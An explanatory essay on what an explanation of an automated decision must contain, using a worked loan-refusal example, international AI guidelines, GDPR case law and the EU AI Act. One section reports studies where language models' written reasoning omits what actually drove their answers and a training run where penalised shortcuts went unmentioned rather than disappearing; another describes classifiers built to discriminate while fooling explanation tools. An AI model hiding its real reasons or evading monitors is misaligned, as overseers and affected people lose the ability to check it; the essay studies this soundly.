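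In June 2026, the list of organisations on the official repository, *Algorithmic transparency records*, included 16 of the 17 departments in the first phase of the mandatory rollout. The exception was the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, which may have had no tool that needed a record. The list is an imperfect guide to who has published. It has 37 entries and omits the Met Office, whose record on its weather-forecasting supercomputer was already public in May 2025. Some agencies' records may be filed under their parent departments, which would help explain why Tesseract counted nearly twice as many bodies.

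### Who reads a register

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) has a short first tier for the general public and a longer second tier for specialists such as journalists and academics. This division matches what members of the public asked for in BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), a study for the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Over about four weeks, 32 people discussed algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing, and designed prototype notices for each.

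The participants thought that all the information should be available somewhere, but most did not expect to look at it unless something went wrong. They expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them. They themselves wanted to know what the algorithm does, why an organisation is using it and how to ask a question. For high-stakes uses, they wanted this before or at the moment they encountered the system. The sample was too small to represent the public, but the finding shows a weakness in relying on a register alone. Publishing a record on a government website does not notify the people affected, and people who don't know that a tool scored them have no reason to search for it.

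Since February 2025, Australia has required government bodies to publish statements about their use of AI. A year later, researchers found that many were hard to locate or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

A British record also covers a tool rather than a single decision. The fictional school software allocates about 3,000 places a year, and one record covers them all. A family whose child did not get a place could learn from the record which criteria apply, who is responsible for the tool, and that they have two weeks to appeal. They could also learn that the software writes a brief explanation of each allocation, but that explanation goes to the council's case officer, and nothing in the example requires the officer to pass it on.

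## Explainability: what an explanation of a decision must contain

The school-places software in the British guidance is explainable, but a family may still get no explanation from the council. A system is explainable if someone can account for its outputs in terms that a given audience understands. An explanation is an account, given to a particular person, of why a particular decision came out as it did. A guideline that requires only explainable systems leaves open whether a bank will explain its decision to the applicant.

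Both definitions depend on the audience. A formula may explain a credit score to a statistician but mean nothing to most applicants. A British government framework quoted by Hooper and Lunn tells public bodies to fit the explanation to the audience, "expert or non-expert", and to have it checked by a diverse team that includes end users.

### Four accounts of one refusal

Someone who asks for an explanation may want to know how the whole system works, how it reached one decision, what would have changed that decision, or whether the decision was justified. A small example separates these. Suppose the scoring company calculates every score like this:

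Score = income in thousands − 0.5 × debt as a percentage of income + 2 × years in current job

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 40. Real credit models use more inputs, but this one is short enough to work through by hand.

The bank could explain its scoring system as a whole by publishing the formula and the cut-off. The applicant earns 42,000, owes 40% of her income and has been in her job for three years, so she scores 42 − 20 + 6 = 28 and the bank refuses her. If the bank gave her the formula but not the figures it recorded for her, she would know the rule it applies to everyone but not how it reached her score.

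An explanation of the decision in her own case would show how much each factor counted against her. This requires a comparison, because an income of 42,000 is high or low only relative to another income. Suppose the average applicant earns 50,000, owes 30% and has five years in the job, for a score of 50 − 15 + 10 = 45. Each factor's contribution is the difference between the two applicants on that factor, multiplied by the factor's weight.

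| Factor | Applicant | Average applicant | Difference × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 42 | 50 | −8 × 1 | −8 |
| Debt (% of income) | 40 | 30 | 10 × −0.5 | −5 |
| Years in job | 3 | 5 | −2 × 2 | −4 |
| Score | 28 | 45 | | −17 |

The contributions add up to the full gap of 17 points, and in this comparison income appears to be the main reason for the refusal. A different comparison can change the ranking. Someone with an income of 45,000, a debt of 30% and five years in the job scores exactly 40 and gets the loan. Compared with that person, the applicant loses 3 points for income, 5 for debt and 4 for years in the job, so debt becomes the main reason. Both rankings are correct, so a bank that must give "the main factors" could choose the comparison that suits it, unless the duty also specifies which one to use.

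To learn what would have changed the decision, she needs to start from the cut-off. She is 12 points short, and any one of three changes would close the gap:

- an income of 54,000, which adds 12 points
- a debt of 16%, because each percentage point costs half a point
- nine years in her job, because each extra year adds two points.

Philosophers and computer scientists call such statements counterfactual explanations. They can be more practical than a list of contributions, though she could act on the third only by waiting six years. Each also assumes that everything else stays the same, which is not quite true here. She owes 16,800, and that debt would be a smaller percentage of a higher income. On an income of 51,000 it would be about 33%, and her score would be just over 40, so the bank's figure of 54,000 would overstate the income she needs.

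An explanation meant to expose errors must contain the data that went into the decision, which matter as much as the arithmetic. Suppose 10,080 of her recorded debt is the data firm's mistake. Her true debt is then 16% of her income, and she should have had the loan. She knows what she owes, so a letter that gives her recorded debt as 16,800 would reveal the mistake, while one that reads only "debt: −5" would not.

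None of these accounts shows whether the rule was fair or who chose it. A person with an average income and average debt who started a new job a year ago scores 50 − 15 + 2 = 37, and the bank refuses. Young people and parents returning to work will often be in this position. To justify the weight on years in the job, someone would need evidence that new employees default more often and an argument that it is fair to count this against them. Someone would also have to justify the cut-off, since the applicant would have passed if it had been 28. If the scoring company chose the weights and the bank chose the cut-off, each would have to justify its own choice.

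### The explanation clauses of three international guidelines

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) addresses "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active role in a system's life cycle. The life cycle includes collecting and processing data, so the term covers the data firm as well as the scoring company and the bank. Each should apply the principles according to its role, but the text does not specify which of them should explain a refusal. It is clearer about who should receive the explanation, referring to "those affected by an AI system", which includes the applicant even though she never used the software.

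The original OECD clause called on AI actors to enable people to challenge an adverse outcome using plain information on "the factors, and the logic" behind it. The May 2024 revision strengthened this in one respect and weakened it in others. The plain information may now include the sources of the data, which could lead the applicant to the data firm's mistake. But AI actors need to supply this information only "where feasible and useful", and the words "and/or" let them choose among sources, factors, processes and logic. A separate clause still calls for information that enables people to challenge an output, without the new qualifier, but it no longer specifies what the information must cover or that it must be plain. The revision does not specify who judges feasibility or to whom the information must be useful, although the OECD describes it as clarifying what AI actors should disclose.

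The OECD's commentary on this clause, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, is more concrete but no more demanding. It lists explanations that AI actors "may consider providing", including the main factors, the data or logic behind the outcome, and the reason a similar-looking case came out differently. The last would help the applicant if a neighbour with the same income and debt had got a loan, because the bank would have to point to the neighbour's nine years in the job. The commentary also warns that explainability can reduce accuracy, harm privacy or security, and add costs for small companies.

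A group of outside experts wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The Commission's summary calls for systems and their decisions to be "explained in a manner adapted to the stakeholder concerned", but does not say who should explain them. The full guidelines add that when a system significantly affects people's lives, "it should be possible to demand a suitable explanation" of its decision-making process, and that the explanation should be timely. They also make deployers responsible for ensuring that the systems they use meet the requirements, which implies that the deployer, such as a bank, should provide the explanation.

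The experts also require decisions to be explainable only "to the extent possible", and they accept that nobody can always tell why a model produced a particular output. In such cases, other measures may replace the explanation, such as keeping records that let someone trace what happened or opening the system to audit. These might satisfy an inspector, but they would not give the applicant her reasons. The group's later self-assessment checklist, published in July 2020, has a further gap because it prompts organisations to consider whether they explained the system's decisions to its users, which at the bank means the loan officer rather than the applicant.

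UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence comes closest of the three texts to requiring an explanation of a single decision. Under it, people should know when AI has informed a decision, and should be able to request explanatory information from "the relevant AI actor" or a public institution. They should also have access to "the reasons for a decision affecting their rights and freedoms". When the effects on the "end user" are not temporary, easily reversible or low-risk, a meaningful explanation should come with the decision.

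Two of these phrases could leave the applicant without an explanation. The end user may be the loan officer rather than the applicant. The bank could also argue that a refusal does not affect her rights, since nobody has a right to a loan, although she could answer that she has a right not to be discriminated against. The Recommendation also allows the level of explainability to vary with context and impact, and to give way to privacy, safety or security.

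| Question | OECD, as revised in 2024 | EU expert group | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain? | AI actors, according to their roles | Not named in the clause; deployers, from the document as a whole | The relevant AI actor or public institution |
| To whom? | Those affected | Those directly and indirectly affected | People whom an AI-informed decision concerns; "end users" in one clause |
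| What? | Data sources, factors, processes and/or logic | The decision-making process | Explanatory information; the reasons for the decision |
| When? | No time given | When the impact is significant, and in good time | On request, or with the decision if the effects are serious |
| Main qualifiers | "Where feasible and useful"; appropriate to the context | "To the extent possible"; other measures may replace an explanation | Appropriate to context and impact; balanced against privacy, safety and security |

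None of these clauses sets a consequence for failing to explain. Their qualifiers are partly justified, since no one can perform an impossible duty and fully explaining every film recommendation would waste effort. But a drafter could limit the duty more precisely, for example by exempting trivial decisions and requiring a bank that cannot explain a refusal to have a person make a new decision on the application. As the clauses are written, the organisation that would have to explain usually also decides whether explaining is feasible.

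Less prominent guidelines have similar gaps. Corrêa and colleagues compare the clause from *ARCC* quoted earlier with the one about looking "under the hood" of a system. *ARCC* also includes an individual "right to know" and a call for audits. The other text mentions neither rights nor audits, but it calls for prompt explanations tailored to regulators, data scientists, business sponsors and consumers. Neither text specifies who must give the explanation.

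### What the bank could send

The bank's options look different when set against these clauses.

| Account | What the bank would send | How far it meets the clauses |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system | The formula and the cut-off of 40 | Meets the OECD's "logic" and the expert group's "decision-making process"; does not meet UNESCO's "reasons for a decision" unless it includes her figures |
| Her decision | Contributions of −8, −5 and −4, with her recorded figures | Meets the OECD's "factors" and UNESCO's "reasons"; probably suitable under the expert group's text |
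| What would have changed it | An income of 54,000, a debt of 16% or nine years in the job | Might count as a suitable or meaningful explanation, but no clause requires it |
| Whether it was justified | Evidence and arguments for the weights and the cut-off | No explanation clause requires it in full |

The bank could satisfy much of the OECD and expert group texts by publishing one web page that describes the formula, without ever writing to the applicant about her own case. This would be harder under UNESCO's text if the bank's refusal counts as a decision affecting her rights.

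The expert group's full guidelines come closest to requiring a justification. They call for explanations of a system's design choices, the reasons for deploying it and how far it shapes the organisation's decisions. Under that clause, the bank might have to explain why it counts years in the job at all. But it could answer that counting them reduces its losses, which would explain the rule without defending it as fair. It could also answer without saying who approved the rule.

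### Explaining opaque models after the fact

All four accounts were available because the formula was short. Many models combine hundreds of inputs through thousands of branching rules, or contain billions of learned numbers, and no one can tell from reading them why they produced a given output. Organisations often explain such "black boxes" after the fact. They may fit a simpler model that imitates the original, or use a method such as SHAP. SHAP assigns each input a contribution, and the contributions add up to the difference between this output and the average output. For the loan formula, SHAP would produce the contributions of −8, −5 and −4 if the average applicant's figures are the averages of the comparison data.

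The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects using a simpler model to explain a black box when decisions have serious consequences. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if the simpler model matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and an applicant cannot tell which group she is in.

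A simple model can match the real model's decision and still give the wrong reason for it. Suppose the real model counts debt double for anyone with less than four years in their job, so that the applicant's true score is 42 − 40 + 6 = 8. A simple model that imitates it with the earlier formula gives her 28. Both scores are too low for approval, so a test that compares only decisions would count the simple model's explanation as a success. Yet if she followed that explanation and raised her income to 54,000, with her debt still at 40%, her real score would be 20 and she would be refused again, because she would need an income of 74,000.

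Rudin's other main argument is that black boxes are often unnecessary. When the data consists of meaningful columns, as a credit file does, simple models can often match complicated ones. In her example, a few rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest on data from Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, the court software mentioned earlier. She concludes that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. This challenges the OECD commentary, which warns that reducing a problem to few enough variables for people to follow may make the system less accurate. That warning is reasonable for images, speech and free text, but a lender ought to show that a simpler credit-scoring model is less accurate before using that to justify a black box.

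In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell offer a partial reply, which is to tell people what small change would have produced a different result. The bank can find such a change by running the real model, rather than an imitation, on altered figures. In the example above, it would enter an income of 54,000, see another refusal and try other incomes until 74,000 produced an approval. The result is true of the real model even if nobody understands how the model works. But it shows only what would have changed the outcome, and the bank still chooses which of many possible changes to report.

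Others question why anyone should demand so much of machines. The philosopher Alex John London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and argues that carefully testing a system's accuracy can matter more than explaining how it works. His argument is persuasive for a diagnosis, where patient and doctor both want the correct answer, but less so for a loan, because an accurate prediction of default does not show whether the bank used acceptable grounds. A test of overall accuracy would also miss the data firm's mistake in one applicant's file.

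Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard than people, whose decisions are opaque too. An experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) supports the claim about people. Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the one on the far right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the fabric. A loan officer's reasons might be no more reliable. This weakens the case for preferring officers to models, but it doesn't justify accepting a poor explanation from either. The bank also has an advantage with the model because it can change one figure and run the case again, whereas an officer would remember the file.

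Methods that explain a model after the fact can also be manipulated. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that discriminated by race on real data but did not discriminate on the artificial cases that the two explanation methods use to probe a model. The resulting explanations pointed to harmless features. A regulator therefore cannot treat a reassuring explanation as proof when the company under investigation controls the model. The experiment is not evidence that lenders do this, since it would require deliberate cheating.

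### Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

Corrêa and colleagues quote the software firm Tieto's guidelines, which promise AI that is explainable and can also "explain itself". They call this approach curious because it places part of the duty to explain on the machine. Language models have since made such self-explanation easy to imitate. A bank could have one read an application, recommend a refusal and draft the letter. The letter would be fluent even if the reasons it gave had no connection with the recommendation.

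Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. They selected the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. The reasoning did so in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In the remaining cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned that the hint had changed the answer.

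Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's internal activity with the model's own description of it. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one pathway that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that found its last digit. When the researchers asked how it got 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding the ones digits and carrying the 1. That method is correct, but the model had not used it. A refusal letter could be wrong in the same way, giving sound reasons that the model did not use to reach its decision.

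These models are now old, but results from 2026 give no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging by the written reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement. Similarly, if a bank trained a model not to mention postcodes in its reasons, the model might go on using them.

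*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters because the best defence of written reasoning applies to tasks too difficult to complete without written steps. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing on such tasks, but weighing three figures in a loan application is not one of them.

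Researchers could in principle study a model's internal workings directly instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand these workings fully, by breaking a network into parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey explains that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including tools that inspect a model's internal activity for signs of trouble. The team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had already turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical aims, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda and colleagues. Both teams still work on interpretability, but no bank can yet obtain a complete account of how a large language model reached a decision.

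The guidelines differ in how well they guard against a plausible but false explanation. The OECD clause covers the factors that "led to" a decision, so a letter that gives other factors does not comply. The words "suitable" and "meaningful" in the other two texts describe how an explanation serves its reader, and an invented reason could seem to meet either standard. None of the three clauses requires anyone to check the explanation. The bank could do so by testing the model as a black box. If the letter gives her debt as the reason, the bank can lower the recorded debt to 16%, keep everything else the same and run the application many times, since a language model's answer may vary between runs. If the model still refuses at the same rate, debt was probably not the reason, or at least did not matter enough to change the outcome.

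A more cautious design would keep the language model out of the decision. The formula would produce the score, and the model would only turn the contributions and recorded figures into plain English. The model could still make a mistake, but an employee could check the letter against the numbers.

### Explicability, and why anyone is owed an explanation

An accurate explanation of the formula behind a decision still leaves out who chose the formula. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), Floridi and Cowls compared six prominent documents containing 47 principles and found that most of the principles fitted under four headings from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. They added a fifth, "explicability", which covers both how a system works (intelligibility) and who is responsible for the way it works (accountability).

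For the applicant, explicability would therefore require the formula and the name of whoever set the weights and the cut-off. She needs both to know what to dispute and with whom. Floridi and Cowls also regard explicability as a condition for the other four principles, since people cannot judge whether a system is just or beneficial without knowing what it does and who answers for it.

A combined principle has a drawback, because a document can adopt the word and only half of its meaning. The EU expert group made explicability one of its four ethical principles, but defined it in terms of open processes, clear communication about what a system can do, and explainable decisions. The group treats accountability as a separate requirement, which it links mainly to fairness. A developer who read only the passage on explicability might not realise that the term was also meant to cover who is responsible.

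The philosopher Scott Robbins objects to the principle that AI should be explainable in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019). He argues that decisions need explaining, not the systems that produce them, and that many uses of AI have too little at stake to require an explanation. For high-stakes decisions, he argues that if people already know which considerations would justify a refusal, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need an opaque model. If they don't know, they can't tell whether the model's reasons are acceptable. The objection is strong in lending, where the relevant considerations are familiar. It goes too far as a general rule, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list every good one in advance. For example, a bank employee who learned that a model was penalising applicants for their first names would know that something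 was wrong.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2020), Mark Coeckelbergh describes responsibility as involving both an agent, who acts and must know what they are doing, and a "patient", whom the action affects and who may demand reasons for it. He observes that discussions of responsibility usually concentrate on the agent. On his account, people owe explanations to other people, and technical explainability is valuable because it helps them give those explanations. When the scoring company sends the bank a chart of each factor's contribution to a score, the applicant has not yet received an explanation.

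Guidelines often blur the distinction between explaining software to the people who operate it and explaining a decision to the person it affects. The loan officer would be the right recipient if explanations existed only to help people operate software, but if the bank owes an explanation because its decision affected someone, it owes it to the applicant. The bank could not avoid that duty by pointing out that nobody is entitled to a loan, since the duty arises from the decision's effect on her. Nor could it fulfil the duty by having a language model write to her unless someone at the bank was prepared to take responsibility for what the letter said.

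Coeckelbergh's argument may also require more than any of the three explanation clauses. An applicant who asks why the bank turned her down may want to know what right it has to judge her by her years in a job, and a list of contributions does not answer that. His argument helps less in deciding which organisation must reply. The bank made the final decision, the scoring company chose the weights and the data firm supplied the false debt, so each affected her but could explain only its own part.

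## The right to an explanation, a review and a remedy

The applicant has a right to an explanation only if some organisation has a duty to explain the decision to her. An explainable scoring system does not by itself create that duty. The duty can exist even when the system is opaque, and the organisation then has to find some way to account for what the system did.

An explanation also doesn't reverse the refusal. The applicant needs other rights to get the decision changed or to be compensated for her losses, and guidelines tend not to distinguish between these rights.

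### Appeal, human review and remedy

An appeal is a request to change a decision. In human review, a person rather than the software reconsiders the decision. A remedy repairs the consequences of a wrong decision.

A person can get human review, a changed decision or compensation without getting the others. Suppose the applicant proves that 10,080 of her recorded debt was the data firm's mistake. The bank enters the correct figure, the software gives her 40 points and the loan is approved, so her appeal succeeds although no person has reconsidered her case. If a loan officer instead rereads the file and confirms the refusal, she has had human review but the decision is the same. And if the bank approves the loan three months late, after she has borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, she has won her appeal but has not recovered the extra interest.

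Brazil's data protection law, as passed in 2018, let people request that a natural person review an automated decision. An amendment soon afterwards removed the reference to a person, so a company may now be able to answer the request by having software do the review.

The few guidelines that mention these rights often put them in a single phrase. The EU expert group's guidelines describe fairness as including the ability to "contest and seek effective redress" against decisions, which combines appeal and remedy. A later passage calls for "accessible mechanisms" that ensure adequate redress, but doesn't specify who should run them or what they should offer, so a bank could plausibly count its complaints address as one.

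UNESCO's Recommendation states that people should be able to make submissions to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. This combines an appeal with human review, but the clause doesn't provide compensation for losses such as the cost of a more expensive loan.

### The Toronto Declaration and Access Now

Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital rights group, launched the Toronto Declaration on discrimination by machine learning systems in May 2018. The declaration treats remedy as a separate subject. It says companies should ensure that people have access to effective remedies, for example by creating clear, independent processes for redress and by "designating roles in the entity responsible for the timely remedy" of problems. Those processes should be subject to appeal and judicial review. It also says governments should provide remedies, which can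 include compensation, sanctions against those responsible and guarantees that the harm will not happen again.

This is more exact than most guidelines, probably because the Declaration draws on international human rights law, where "remedy" already has an established meaning. That source also limits the Declaration, because human rights treaties bind states, while companies have only a softer responsibility to respect the rights in them. The Declaration's measures for companies are examples of what they might do. Its focus on discrimination also limits its use to the loan applicant, because a debt can be recorded by mistake without any discrimination.

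Access Now's guide for lawmakers, *Creating a Data Protection Framework* (2018), lists a right to explanation among the rights that a data protection law should make binding. The right covers the logic and consequences of automated processing. The guide separately calls for an independent authority with enforcement powers. The applicant would have this right and someone to enforce it only if a legislature followed the advice. Access Now drew many of its recommendations from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), although it was then disputed whether the GDPR included a right to explanation.

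### What the GDPR provides

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Four articles matter most to someone refused a loan.

| Article | When it applies | What the controller must do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | When it collects data from the person | Tell her about any automated decision-making, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences |
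| 14 | When it gets the data from someone else | Give her the same information |
| 15 | When she asks | Give her the same information and a copy of her data |
| 22 | When a decision based solely on automated processing has legal or similarly significant effects | Avoid such decisions unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or she explicitly consents |

If the controller relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22 also entitles the person affected to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The article doesn't mention an explanation. The word appears only in recital 71 of the preamble, which lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the suitable safeguards. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves.

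The GDPR sets much firmer deadlines and penalties than any guideline. A controller normally has one month to answer a request under Article 15. Regulators can fine a controller that breaches any of these four articles up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a particular decision. They argued that the GDPR guarantees only the general explanation, through what they called a "right to be informed".

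Their argument had three main steps. The European Parliament wanted the binding safeguards to include an explanation of the decision, but the final text left it in the recital, which suggests that legislators chose not to make it binding. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide information when they obtain the data, usually before making any decision, so that information can only describe the system. Article 15 repeats their wording, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", so it probably requires nothing more.

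Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is "meaningful" only if it is useful to the person who receives it, and that she needs to understand a decision to contest it. They also rejected the sharp division between systems and decisions. The loan formula supports them on this point, because anyone who has the formula, the cut-off and the applicant's recorded figures can work out exactly why she scored 28. The division matters more for an opaque model, where a general description may reveal little about any one case.

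Both sides had a reasonable reading of an unclear text. Wachter and her co-authors had the stronger argument about the drafting history, but their reading had the awkward result that a person could contest a decision under Article 22 without being entitled to know the reasons for it.

### SCHUFA and the problem of the human in between

In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU ruled in 2023 that a score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if lenders draw strongly on it. The scoring company therefore has to comply with Article 22. It must have one of the three permitted grounds for the decision, and it must supply information about the logic involved when the person asks. If the rules on automated decisions had applied only to the lender, even a generous reading of Article 15 would not have helped OQ, the woman in the case. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law authorised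 this kind of scoring.

*How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that the judgment did not determine how much information the person should get. The judgment also did not address SCHUFA's claim that its weights were a trade secret.

### Dun & Bradstreet and a €10 phone contract

The Court of Justice of the EU gave the answers in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that because of trade secrecy it did not have to tell her anything more than it already had.

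The company lost in October 2019, when the Austrian court found that CK could not understand her score from what it had supplied, which included a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". That decision was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, ruled that the company had done enough, even though the company had provided nothing new. CK then sued again.

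Dun & Bradstreet gave CK information showing that she had very good credit, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by the Vienna court concluded that the company should disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also concluded that the company should list scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

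The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The controller must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. The judges compared language versions of the GDPR, some of which use a word closer to "useful" or "relevant" than to "meaningful", and treated these senses as complementary. They relied mainly on the purpose of the right, arguing that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

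This largely vindicated Selbst and Powles, although the judges found the right in Article 15, read with recital 71, rather than in Article 22. The ruling also describes what an explanation must be like:

- A complex formula is not enough, and nor is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The person must be able to tell which of her data the controller used.
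- A complicated system does not excuse the controller from explaining.
- For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

For the loan applicant, the last of these would be a counterfactual explanation, such as the level of debt at which she would have got the loan. That alone would not reveal the false debt, but the ruling confirms that Article 15 separately entitles her to see her recorded data. With both the explanation and the data, she could find the mistake and know that correcting it would have got her the loan.

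Trade secrecy can still limit what she sees. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much to pass on. The same applies when an explanation would expose other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. SCHUFA could no longer refuse an explanation simply by citing secrecy, though OQ might never see the exact weights.

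The ruling came more than five years after CK's first victory. It did not entitle her to a phone contract, and the Vienna court still had to apply it.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can obtain from the deployer of an AI system, such as a bank, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the article in its marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

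The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III covers areas such as education, employment and essential services. It also lists systems for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and water supply, but Article 86 excludes them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use.

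Article 86's main advantage over the GDPR is that it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a loan officer's involvement would not remove the right to an explanation. If a bank's officers often overrule the score, the SCHUFA ruling might not apply, but the bank would still have based its decision partly on the system's output.

Other EU or national law can restrict the right in Article 86, which applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the GDPR already provides it for many solely automated decisions. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, also covers consumer loans. When a lender's assessment involves automated processing, the directive entitles the consumer to get an explanation from the lender, express her point of view and request a review of both the assessment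 and the decision. Article 86 may therefore add little for an ordinary loan.

Article 86 also applies only to AI systems, which by definition must infer from their input how to generate an output. If the scoring company's staff chose the weights in the loan formula by hand, the bank could argue that the formula is ordinary software and that Article 86 does not apply, even though the applicant would have the same need for an explanation.

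The right in Article 86 is also limited to an explanation, and doesn't include a right to contest the decision, have a person reconsider it or recover a loss. The article doesn't oblige the scoring company to help, so a bank that bought only a score would depend on other provisions, or on its contract, to find out what the main elements were.

### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed two laws under the name Digital Omnibus, one on AI and one on data. As of early December 2026, only the AI law is in force.

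*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postpones most duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General date of application, which covers Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for Annex III systems, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
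| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation does not change the wording of Article 86, and the article is not in the postponed parts of the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the regulation moves only the dates it specifically addresses. Formally, then, people have had a right to an explanation under Article 86 since 2 August 2026.

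The right may have little practical effect until December 2027. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk have been postponed, so a bank could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them is also postponed, so an applicant might not know there was anything to ask about. The bank might not know the answer either, because the developer's duty to give deployers instructions that help them interpret the system's output is postponed too.

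The transitional rule in Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. The Act applies to high-risk systems put on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, a bank could keep using a scoring system from 2026 for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. The exemption also covers new copies of an old model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but banks have no such deadline.

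The GDPR has not changed yet. The Commission's data proposal would have turned the right in Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have let companies treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22 from a draft. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a later draft also narrowed a proposed exemption from Article 13 so that employers and public bodies could not use it.

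The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as planned. Articles 13 to 15 and 22 therefore remain as the CJEU interpreted them, and the final law could differ from the Council's position.

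### Rules in the United States

American lenders have for decades had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The rule makes no exception for decisions made by software, and an applicant can sue a lender that breaks it.

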